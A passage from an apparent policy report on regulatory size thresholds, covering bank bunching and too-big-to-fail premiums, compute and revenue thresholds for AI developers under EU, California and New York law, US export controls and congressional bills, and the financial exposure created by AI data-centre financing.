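Ballew and colleagues compared banks near the threshold with others before and after the act, which gives more reason to think the threshold caused some of this. They also found that the banks that grew quickly past the threshold bought larger and riskier targets. The rule was intended to make banks safer, but it may have encouraged some to take on riskier business all at once.

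### Paying to become too big to fail

A bank that merges to get past $10 billion in assets wants to spread its costs. Nobody expects a government to rescue a bank because it has $11 billion. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, studied much larger mergers to find out whether banks also grow in the hope of a rescue. These mergers took place when American regulators had never said how big a bank had to be to be rescued.

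Brewer and Jagtiani studied 406 mergers between listed banks from 1991 to 2004 to see whether buyers paid higher premiums when the merger lifted the combined bank above $100 billion in assets for the first time. A buyer usually pays more than the market value of the target's shares, and the difference is the merger premium. If the shares are worth $10 billion five days before the announcement and the buyer offers $13 billion, the premium is $3 billion. Brewer and Jagtiani controlled for the banks' risk, growth, relative size and region.

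Eight mergers took the buyer above $100 billion in assets, and the buyers paid at least $15.3 billion extra for them, at least half of the total premium. Buyers already above $100 billion paid no significant extra premium for a smaller bank. Investors also seem to have approved, because the combined market value of buyer and target rose when such mergers were announced, and the merged banks could borrow more cheaply afterwards. Brewer and Jagtiani regard $15.3 billion as a minimum because some of the benefit presumably went to the buyers' own shareholders and lenders.

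The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Eight deals are very few, and the researchers settled on $100 billion after trying several other definitions. When they measured premiums as a percentage, the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. A bank that large was also likely to operate nationally, so buyers may have been paying for market power. An earlier study of mergers in the 1980s, which Brewer and Jagtiani used as their starting point, found little sign that banks merged to exploit the government's safety net.

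A cleaner test came in 1984, when a senior regulator told Congress, in effect, that the 11 largest banks could not be allowed to fail. According to a study that Brewer and Jagtiani summarise, shares in the banks that investors thought were covered rose that day by an average of 1.3 percent more than the market's movement would explain. Shares in banks just below the cut-off did worst. The banks' own business had not changed, so the rise is good evidence that investors valued the prospect of a rescue.

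Some banks now seem to stay just below $100 billion in assets. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that banks began to bunch there after $100 billion became a regulatory threshold in 2020. Six regional banks were just short of it in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). One reason is that a set of regulatory duties now begins at that size. Another is that a $100 billion bank is a much smaller part of the industry than it was in the 1990s, so a rescue is less certain. A bank can have an incentive both to stay small to avoid duties and to grow to gain a rescue, and which is stronger depends on its size.

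### Why a fast-growing firm has little reason to wait

The formula for the cost of bunching also shows what a firm would lose by stopping at a threshold it could easily pass.

| Natural size, relative to the threshold | Profit lost by staying at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.4% |
| 1.5 times | 6% |
| 2 times | 15% |
| 4 times | 40% |

A firm that could double in size would stay below the threshold only if the duties cost more than 15 percent of its profits. That is more than 35 times the estimated cost for American banks at the $10 billion threshold. The formula describes a bank, and a digital platform would probably lose more by staying small, because its users have a reason to move to whichever rival keeps growing.

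Fast growth also makes bunching hard to see. A bank growing at 5 percent a year takes about two years to go from $9 billion to $10 billion, while a firm that doubles every year takes eight weeks. Silicon Valley Bank didn't pause at the $100 billion threshold. A lack of bunching among fast-growing firms therefore doesn't show that the duties cost little to comply with.

A fast-growing digital firm is more likely to change what the regulator counts than to limit its growth. It can dispute who qualifies as a user, as Zalando did, or arrange loans that other companies fund. An AI developer may be able to change how its computing power is counted in a similar way. These methods are more dangerous than a bank's decision to stay small because the firm keeps growing while the measured figure does not.

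The prospect of a government rescue probably matters less to a digital firm than to a bank, at least at first. A bank benefits mainly because lenders accept a lower interest rate. A firm financed by its shareholders has few lenders, and governments that rescue a firm often leave its shareholders with heavy losses. The prospect of rescue would matter more if the firm began to borrow heavily.

### Designing against avoidance

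A rule that measures a firm's size on a single date gives the firm a reason to shrink for that date. Averaging over four quarters makes this much harder, but it adds delay. Whether a firm grows by 5 percent a year or doubles, its four-quarter average passes the threshold about four months after its actual size does. By then the slower firm is 2 percent above the threshold and the faster one is 27 percent above it. A regulator could use the latest figure to decide when the rules start to apply to a firm and the average to decide when they stop. A firm with one unusually large quarter would then come under the rules unnecessarily, so this works best if the initial duties are light.

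The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* warns that a single asset threshold can create a "cliff", where one more dollar of assets brings a large new burden. A sliding scale removes the cliff. For example, a regulator could replace a flat $5 million charge on every bank above $10 billion with a charge of 0.05 percent of assets above $10 billion. A bank with $10.1 billion would then pay $50,000, and one with $20 billion would pay $5 million. Capital requirements can rise gradually in this way, but many other duties, such as having a plan for the firm's own closure, are all-or-nothing.

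As a compromise, the Fed's 2019 categories replaced the sharp increase in requirements at $50 billion with several smaller increases. The Cleveland Fed found that bunching below $50 billion declined and that banks crossed that size about twice as often. Bunching then appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. The weaker bunching below $250 billion makes sense because that threshold mostly tightens existing requirements, while the one at $100 billion adds new kinds. The smaller increases seem to have spread avoidance across more thresholds without ending it. Evidence above $100 billion is thin because only five banks grew past that size in the four years after the change, when pandemic deposits and inflation were making all banks larger.

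A rule that holds firms back can still be a good one. Liberty Street Economics quotes Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that increase with size to a progressive tax on bank size. If large banks endanger everyone else, a rule that keeps some of them smaller reduces that danger. This argument is weak at $10 billion, where one bank's failure would not be systemic, and much stronger at several hundred billion.

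Indexing the threshold to inflation would spare a bank that had $7.2 billion in assets in 2010 and passed $10 billion by 2024 only because American prices rose by about 40 percent. But firms that cross an indexed threshold would still take on its obligations all at once, and a threshold that rises too far can leave important cases unexamined. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* notes that, after changes to the American threshold for reporting mergers, the vast majority of mergers go ahead without antitrust review. A company can then grow through many small acquisitions that no authority examines.

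Rules against splitting stop a firm from dividing itself into pieces that are each below the threshold. Without them, a group with $24 billion in assets could avoid the threshold by owning three banks with $8 billion each. Dodd-Frank prevents this by counting everything under the top holding company. Deciding what belongs to a group is difficult, because a strict ownership test misses partners that depend entirely on the firm, while a loose one includes companies that only share an investor with it.

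Regulators can also prepare for firms that cross a threshold by merging. According to American Banker, supervisors start asking a bank how it plans to cross $10 billion when it reaches about $8 billion. They could also approve a merger only if the combined bank is ready to comply from the first day. That would remove the delay in compliance for firms that grow by acquisition, but it would slow mergers, including some that would rescue a weak bank.

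A periodic review lets lawmakers correct a badly set threshold. Bunching just below the threshold gives them evidence that doesn't come from the firms' own surveys, but this evidence takes years to accumulate and requires many firms of similar size. Reviews also attract lobbying. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) complains that thresholds invite political bargaining over arbitrary numbers, and a fixed review date gives lobbyists time to prepare. A firm that expects the threshold to rise also has another reason to wait just below it. Lawmakers can limit this by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a change.

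### Letting firms out again

A firm that can escape its duties by shrinking has a reason to reduce the risk it poses, as GE Capital did before it lost its designation. If designation were permanent, shrinking would not remove the duties, so the firm might as well keep growing. But a firm may also sell assets just before regulators measure its size and buy them back later. Requiring a full year below the threshold, as the EU does for online platforms, makes this harder, but it also keeps some firms under duties that are no longer needed.

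Designation can benefit a firm, because it suggests to lenders that the government would not let the firm fail. In 1984 the banks that investors believed were protected gained that advantage without any new duties. But MetLife's lawsuit suggests that its managers thought the duties would cost more than designation was worth. A regulator can take such a lawsuit as a sign that designation isn't a subsidy, and should worry more if a large firm asks to be designated.

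## Which thresholds already catch large AI developers

The European Union, California and New York have each set a threshold specifically for AI developers. All three start with the computing power used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before the model has any users, so the threshold can take effect much earlier than one based on users or revenue. But computing power is a poor guide to how many people will depend on the model, and developers can dispute how to count it, much as Zalando disputed how to count its users.

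### What a training-compute threshold counts

To train a language model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

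Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. A developer would need about 2,900 such chips running for 100 days to reach the EU's threshold, and 29,000 to reach California's. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million for the EU's threshold and $140 million for California's.

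### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets basic duties for developers of all general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter duties for developers of those with "systemic risk". A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

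These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can therefore come under the stricter rules while it is still training the model. It can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

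The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's size, training data, results on capability tests and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. This power matters for models like DeepSeek's V3, which became one of the world's best-known models with about a third of the threshold compute.

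### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense from bank supervisors. In finance, the term describes how trouble at one firm spreads to others and to the wider economy. Under the AI Act, it means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale to the products built on them.

If one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and lets only 200 researchers use it, and another trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and sells it to 400 banks, which use it to decide on loans, the AI Act's presumption covers only the first model. A financial regulator would worry much more about the second, because an update that made it reject sound applications could lead all 400 banks to cut lending to the same businesses in the same week.

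Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider the Act's definition of systemic risk too narrow. They argue that research on systemic risk has long focused on how the parts of a system interact, while the Act's definition is based mainly on the properties of individual models. They see no reason to call harms such as large-scale discrimination or false information systemic only when an advanced model causes them, since ordinary models can cause them too.

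They identify four ways in which AI could cause systemic harm:

- Many organisations rely on one model, so they all suffer from its errors.
- Several models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data.
- A large online platform spreads a model's harmful output.
- An institution such as a court or a bank builds a model into its decisions.

The loan model fits both the first and the last description. Hacker and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) identifies systemic risk better, and its strictest tier at least starts with how many people a service reaches.

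The AI Act's approach makes sense for a different kind of danger. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, one user might be enough to cause a disaster, and a regulator who waited for millions of users would act too late. Both meanings are useful, but a model's status under the AI Act is not evidence that its developer's bankruptcy would harm the economy.

### California and New York

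California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, and it may not punish certain employees who disclose dangers. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow that plan, and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state.

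California's compute threshold excludes some well-known developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use it to decide which countries have a frontier developer. Outside estimates of training compute put the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below it at the end of July 2026. A European developer can therefore be subject to the EU's stricter duties even if its model is below California's threshold.

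The revenue test delays the heavier duties for a fast-growing company. If a developer has $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027, its revenue for the year might pass $500 million by the summer of 2027, but the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028. A company that trains a very large model and sells nothing would stay in the lighter tier indefinitely.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version follows California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its duties do not take effect until 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will oversee the law. Illinois has also enacted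 a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whether compute is a good measure

Compute has two advantages over most other measures. A developer budgets for it before training starts, so both it and the regulator can prepare. Compute is also hard to hide, because someone must supply thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. A cloud company will notice a customer renting 29,000 chips for 100 days, even if it doesn't know exactly what the customer is training. A regulator could compare the cloud company's records with the developer's own figure.

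The main objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2025 and 3.3 × 10^24 in 2026. The 2026 model would be just as capable of causing harm, but it would fall below the EU's threshold.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold every year if the rule is meant to cover every model with a dangerous ability. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the regulator would have to raise the threshold instead, because developers spend more on training over time. The AI Act refers to "the most advanced" models, which suggests the second aim, although a model that could help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one.

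Distillation causes a second problem. A developer can give a small model much of a large one's ability, with little compute, by training it on the large model's answers. Suppose a company uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Together these are about a fifth of the EU's threshold, so the small model would cross it only if the regulator also counted the large model's original training.

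Developers have also shifted effort away from the main training run. They train the finished model further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and let it spend longer on each question. California's law counts the further training but not the computing done when people use the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5.

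Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that models for different purposes, such as producing text or images, use very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not measure how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. They advise against using compute alone, and think it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that may need closer scrutiny. This is a reasonable compromise, provided that the regulator can also examine a model the filter missed.

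### The California criteria

California's governor asked for the expert report in September 2024. It describes four kinds of threshold, which become measurable at different times.

| Kind of threshold | Example | When a regulator can apply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time | A small company can build an influential model |
| Cost | Training compute | Before or during training | A cheap model can be dangerous |
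| Model | Success at finding software flaws | After training | Experts must agree on a reliable test |
| Impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers may not know who uses a freely downloadable model |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups from paperwork, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If they want to prevent cyberattacks, they should test whether a model can carry them out. The number and type of users are better measures if the concern is that many people depend on a service.

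The regulator also has to consider when the figure can be known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. A user threshold can't help a regulator control how a developer selects training data, because the developer learns only after release that it is covered. If companies decide whether a rule applies to them, few may say that it does, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

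The report also recommends letting regulators replace a measure altogether, not only change its value. The AI Act lets the Commission do some of this itself. If lawmakers had fixed the threshold at 10^25 with no way to change it, every large gain in efficiency would have required new legislation.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the bill as an application of the report. The final law uses compute as a first filter, as the experts suggested, but its second test is revenue, a general business measure of the kind they warned about. Although the revenue test spares small companies the heavier paperwork, revenue is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

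### Regulating the developer by its research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the rules to the developer as a whole if its annual spending on AI research and development exceeded a set amount. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses new ones internally. They also argue that rules tied to single models will keep falling behind changes in training methods.

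A threshold of $1 billion a year in AI spending would cover a company that spends $3 billion on ten medium-sized models, even if each one falls below 10^26 operations. It would also cover a company that spends the money on distillation, further training or experiments that never lead to a product. A company could be covered without having any revenue, while a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a small AI team would not be covered.

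Using spending on AI research as the measure answers one of the objections that Bommasani and colleagues raise to thresholds based on the developer. They worry that general measures of size would cover huge companies that are only trying out AI and miss leading developers with relatively few employees.

It doesn't answer their other objection, that a company with modest resources can build an influential model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That excludes salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, so the company's total research spending was certainly much higher. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it exceeded any particular threshold.

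Companies would also argue about what counts. A carmaker could classify its self-driving work as vehicle engineering, and a cloud company could treat chips as equipment bought for customers. Regulators could require audited figures and count all affiliates together, but the audited figures would arrive only after the end of the year, later than figures on compute.

The proposal would work better as an addition to model-based rules than as a replacement. A developer that spends billions needs good security and internal controls whichever model it is training, and one company-wide rule can require them. But covering a small developer with a dangerous model requires a rule based on what the model can do.

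### OpenAI and Anthropic under six tests

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The table compares both companies with the AI thresholds and with four tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Measure and threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US designation by FSOC | 85 percent of revenue or assets from finance | Almost all revenue comes from AI, so it is not eligible | The same | Scope |
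| DSA, strictest tier | 45 million monthly EU users of a platform or search engine | 159.1 million for ChatGPT search, designated in August 2026 | No designated service | Size or scope for Anthropic |
| DMA gatekeeper | Turnover or market value, and user numbers held for three years in a listed service | Above 45 million users only since 2025, not designated | Worth about $1.75 trillion in November 2026, not designated | Size over time for OpenAI, scope for Anthropic |
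| UK strategic market status | Entrenched market power, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK | Annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, not designated | Annualised revenue of about $30 billion in April 2026, not designated | Measure, since the regulator must prove market power |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | About 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 on an outside estimate, so covered | No official figure, but almost certainly covered | None |
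| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, so in the heavier tier | Annualised revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so in the heavier tier | None |

The market value given for Anthropic is the one the Associated Press reported after the company's first day of trading. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it exceeds the revenue earned over the year. The California result still holds, because at a rate of $9 billion a year, Anthropic would have earned about $750 million in December 2025 alone.

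The companies' conduct also supports the last two rows. Both signed the code of practice, including its chapter on models with systemic risk, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53.

The three general tests for digital firms fit OpenAI better than Anthropic, because ChatGPT has a very large public audience. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which build its models into their own products. If an insurer uses Claude to handle claims, the insurer's customers don't visit an Anthropic website, so a regulator counting visitors would miss them. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fell below the thresholds of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the same reason.

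Anthropic passes the DMA's financial test many times over, but generative AI isn't on the law's list of services. The main obstacle to applying the DMA to OpenAI is the three-year condition, assuming that ChatGPT's search function also reaches the required number of business users.

In the UK, both companies have probably passed the turnover minimum or soon will, but the Competition and Markets Authority would still have to show that their market power is entrenched. That is hard to show while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are overtaking one another every few months. The authority left Google's AI assistant, Gemini, out of its 2025 decision on Google's search business, though it said it would keep this under review.

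FSOC is the only body in the table whose purpose is to prevent a firm's failure from damaging the economy, and it can't designate either company. The two tests that clearly cover both companies deal with dangerous models, so neither requires a company to hold capital or plan for what happens to its customers if it goes bankrupt.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has also restricted AI models without using any threshold. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

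The policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks, in April. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the government has one in practice.

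The Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published its user figure. Officials acted much faster in Anthropic's case, where the models were off the market and back within 19 days. They didn't have to wait for a user count or show that the models had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic had no figure to dispute.

However, other developers couldn't tell from the action which models would be next. In late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model under the voluntary framework, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). A company facing this uncertainty has good reason to comply with an informal request, even if it believes the law is on its side. The government can then favour one developer over another without having to explain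 why.

An emergency power is still worth having, because no threshold will cover every danger. Congress could limit its use to a few weeks at a time and require the government to give the company written reasons that a court can review. Officials should be able to restrict a model for longer only if it meets published criteria.

### The proposals in Congress

Federal lawmakers have moved from thresholds based on developer size towards broader control of the most advanced models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to ArcaMax, its main duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California uses the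 same revenue threshold.

In July the two turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set tiers of duties based on developer size, with independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and two further proposals had appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

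| Proposal | Whom it is aimed at | When the main check happens | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones in the July version | Through regular evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release, which would need government approval | Independent organisations |
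| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models, including models they use only internally | Before a company uses or releases the model | Government evaluators inside the company |

None of the three proposals is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals differ most over models that a company uses only internally. A requirement to get approval before release would not cover a developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only to design the next one. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use, and would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models become more capable.

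Any of these bills would still need a workable definition of "frontier". Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, promises rules "built to adapt as the technology changes" but gives no threshold. Letting a regulator set the threshold would make it easier to update, but it would also give companies less certainty and move the lobbying from Congress to the Commerce Department.

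Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. A developer that doubled in size every year would be 2.8 times as large by then. The bill reduces the danger by giving the Commerce Secretary power to halt a model in an emergency almost immediately.

### Whether the thresholds protect incumbents

Critics often say these rules protect the companies that already lead the industry. That criticism sharpened in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked. The bill would have treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*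 (2026).

Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies over time. At the prices assumed earlier, a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP for about $14 million. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the same training run will cost $3.5 million four years later, which many start-ups can afford.

Compliance also costs a small company relatively more. If the duties cost $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million but 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. The simulation in which the largest American banks gained market share after the Dodd-Frank Act gives some reason to think this difference matters. A licensing system could favour incumbents further, because they can keep selling their existing models while a new company waits for its first approval.

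The usual reply is that the laws exempt small developers. In California, the heavier duties apply only to companies that have trained a very large model and earned more than $500 million in a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would face only the lighter duties, even if it trained such a model. The rule therefore puts the heaviest costs on incumbents and gives smaller rivals an advantage until they meet both conditions.

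This reply works well for California's law and less well for a rule based on compute alone. Its drawback is that a company exempt from the heavier duties may have a model as dangerous as any incumbent's. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by matching each duty to its purpose. They could require every developer of a dangerous model to test it and report accidents, and require only large companies to publish long plans and pay for annual audits. The government could also do some of the testing for small developers at public expense.

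What a rule would do is stronger evidence than who drafted it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also accused Anthropic of putting its business first, but for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A bill can have both faults by covering too many companies and requiring too little of the largest.

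Nobody can yet measure how the thresholds affect competition. California's law has been in force for less than a year, New York's duties have not begun, and too few companies train models near 10^26 operations to tell whether developers are deliberately staying below the threshold. Regulators could start recording now how much each covered developer spends on compliance and how many companies stop just short of a threshold. If several developers announce models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the claim that thresholds harm competition will deserve more weight.

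## Judging whether an AI firm's failure would be systemic

The AI laws that cover OpenAI and Anthropic don't address what would happen to lenders, suppliers and customers if a developer ran out of money. The Federal Reserve didn't look closely at how companies pay for AI data centres until November 2026, and much less is known about which essential services depend on which models.

An AI developer could harm the economy in three ways. It could go bankrupt and leave lenders and suppliers unpaid. Its service could stop for hours or days even though the company is solvent. Or its model could keep running with a fault that affects all its users.

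| Event | Who suffers first | What limits the damage | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Lenders, suppliers and shareholders | Rivals that take over customers, or a buyer for the business | Backup computers |
| Outage | Customers who can't work without the service | A second model that customers have already tested | More capital |
| Shared fault | People affected by the users' decisions | Early checks, and users who rely on different models | Keeping the service running |

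A long outage could drive customers away and bankrupt the company. But bankruptcy doesn't have to stop the service, just as bankrupt airlines often keep flying.

### Who would lose the money

In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Sarah Myers West listed OpenAI's largest contracts for the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. She helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing worth $300 billion from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. These contracts total $610 billion, and chip deals take the total above $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid the $610 billion evenly over six years, it would pay about $100 billion a year, five times its annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

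Some suppliers also fund their customers. Nvidia announced that it would invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. In a simple version of such a deal, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and the developer's future orders.

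When a customer breaks a contract, the supplier usually loses less than the contract's stated value. Oracle, for example, could cancel data centres it hadn't started and rent the finished ones to somebody else. The danger is greater where a supplier has already borrowed to build.

Suppose a company spends $15 billion on a data centre, $12 billion of it borrowed, because an AI developer has promised to pay $3 billion a year in rent. Running the site costs $500 million a year and interest costs about $1 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion to repay the loan. If the developer fails and a new tenant pays only half the rent, nothing is left for repayment. If the lenders then sell the site for $8 billion, they recover $4 billion less than they lent.

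Guarantees can move this loss to a stronger company. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), chipmakers sometimes guarantee the future value of chips that AI developers pledge to lenders. If a chipmaker had guaranteed $3 billion in the example, the lenders would lose only $1 billion. But the chipmaker would have to pay while its own sales were falling.

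The Fed and the Bank of England have tried to add up these promises. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Fed's figures, and *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026) reports the Bank of England's. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) names the companies that the Bank of England counted.

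| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Companies counted | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX |
| Debt on their balance sheets | About $800 billion | Part of the total below |
| Leases, guarantees and purchase commitments | More than $3 trillion | Part of the total below |
| Total | Not added up, because the figures aren't comparable | Just over $4 trillion |
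| New borrowing in 2026 | More than $680 billion by October, for advanced computing by any company | More than $305 billion in bonds, for the full year |

Neither total is a forecast of losses. The Fed counts a payment due in ten years at its full amount, although at 5 percent interest $100 paid then is worth $61 today. The companies will also receive something for most of the money, such as the use of a building.

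OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. The figures mostly show commitments that larger companies have made because they expect demand for AI to keep growing. These companies would take many of the first losses if a developer failed, and several earn large profits from other businesses. Oracle looks more vulnerable because it depends on one customer for a $300 billion contract.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, private lenders and utilities involved in the building boom. A 10 percent loss on that exposure would be painful, at about $100 billion, but American banks together have more than $2 trillion in equity, and most of these companies would survive the failure of one AI developer. The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, and it includes these exposures in its annual stress test.

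Less is known about the other lenders. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier debt, often through separate companies set up for a single project. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A life insurer with heavy losses might sell other bonds to raise cash and push their prices down, though it wouldn't face a run as fast as a bank's.

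The debt is also growing quickly. The amount borrowed for advanced computing by October 2026 was more than five times the $130 billion borrowed in all of 2023. This borrowing's share of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies rose from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need more money in 2027. The BIS has warned that the end of the AI boom could damage lending as badly as the 2008 crisis did, according to Stanciuc (2026).

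That warning concerns a bust across the whole industry. Whether one developer's bankruptcy would cause such a bust depends on why the developer fails. Suppose AI developers spend $200 billion a year on computing and one of them, which spends $60 billion, fails because of bad management. If its customers move to rivals, and the rivals rent $50 billion of the computing it gave up, total demand for computing falls by only 5 percent. If it instead fails because customers everywhere have decided AI isn't worth the price, demand could fall by a third or more, and its rivals would be in trouble too.

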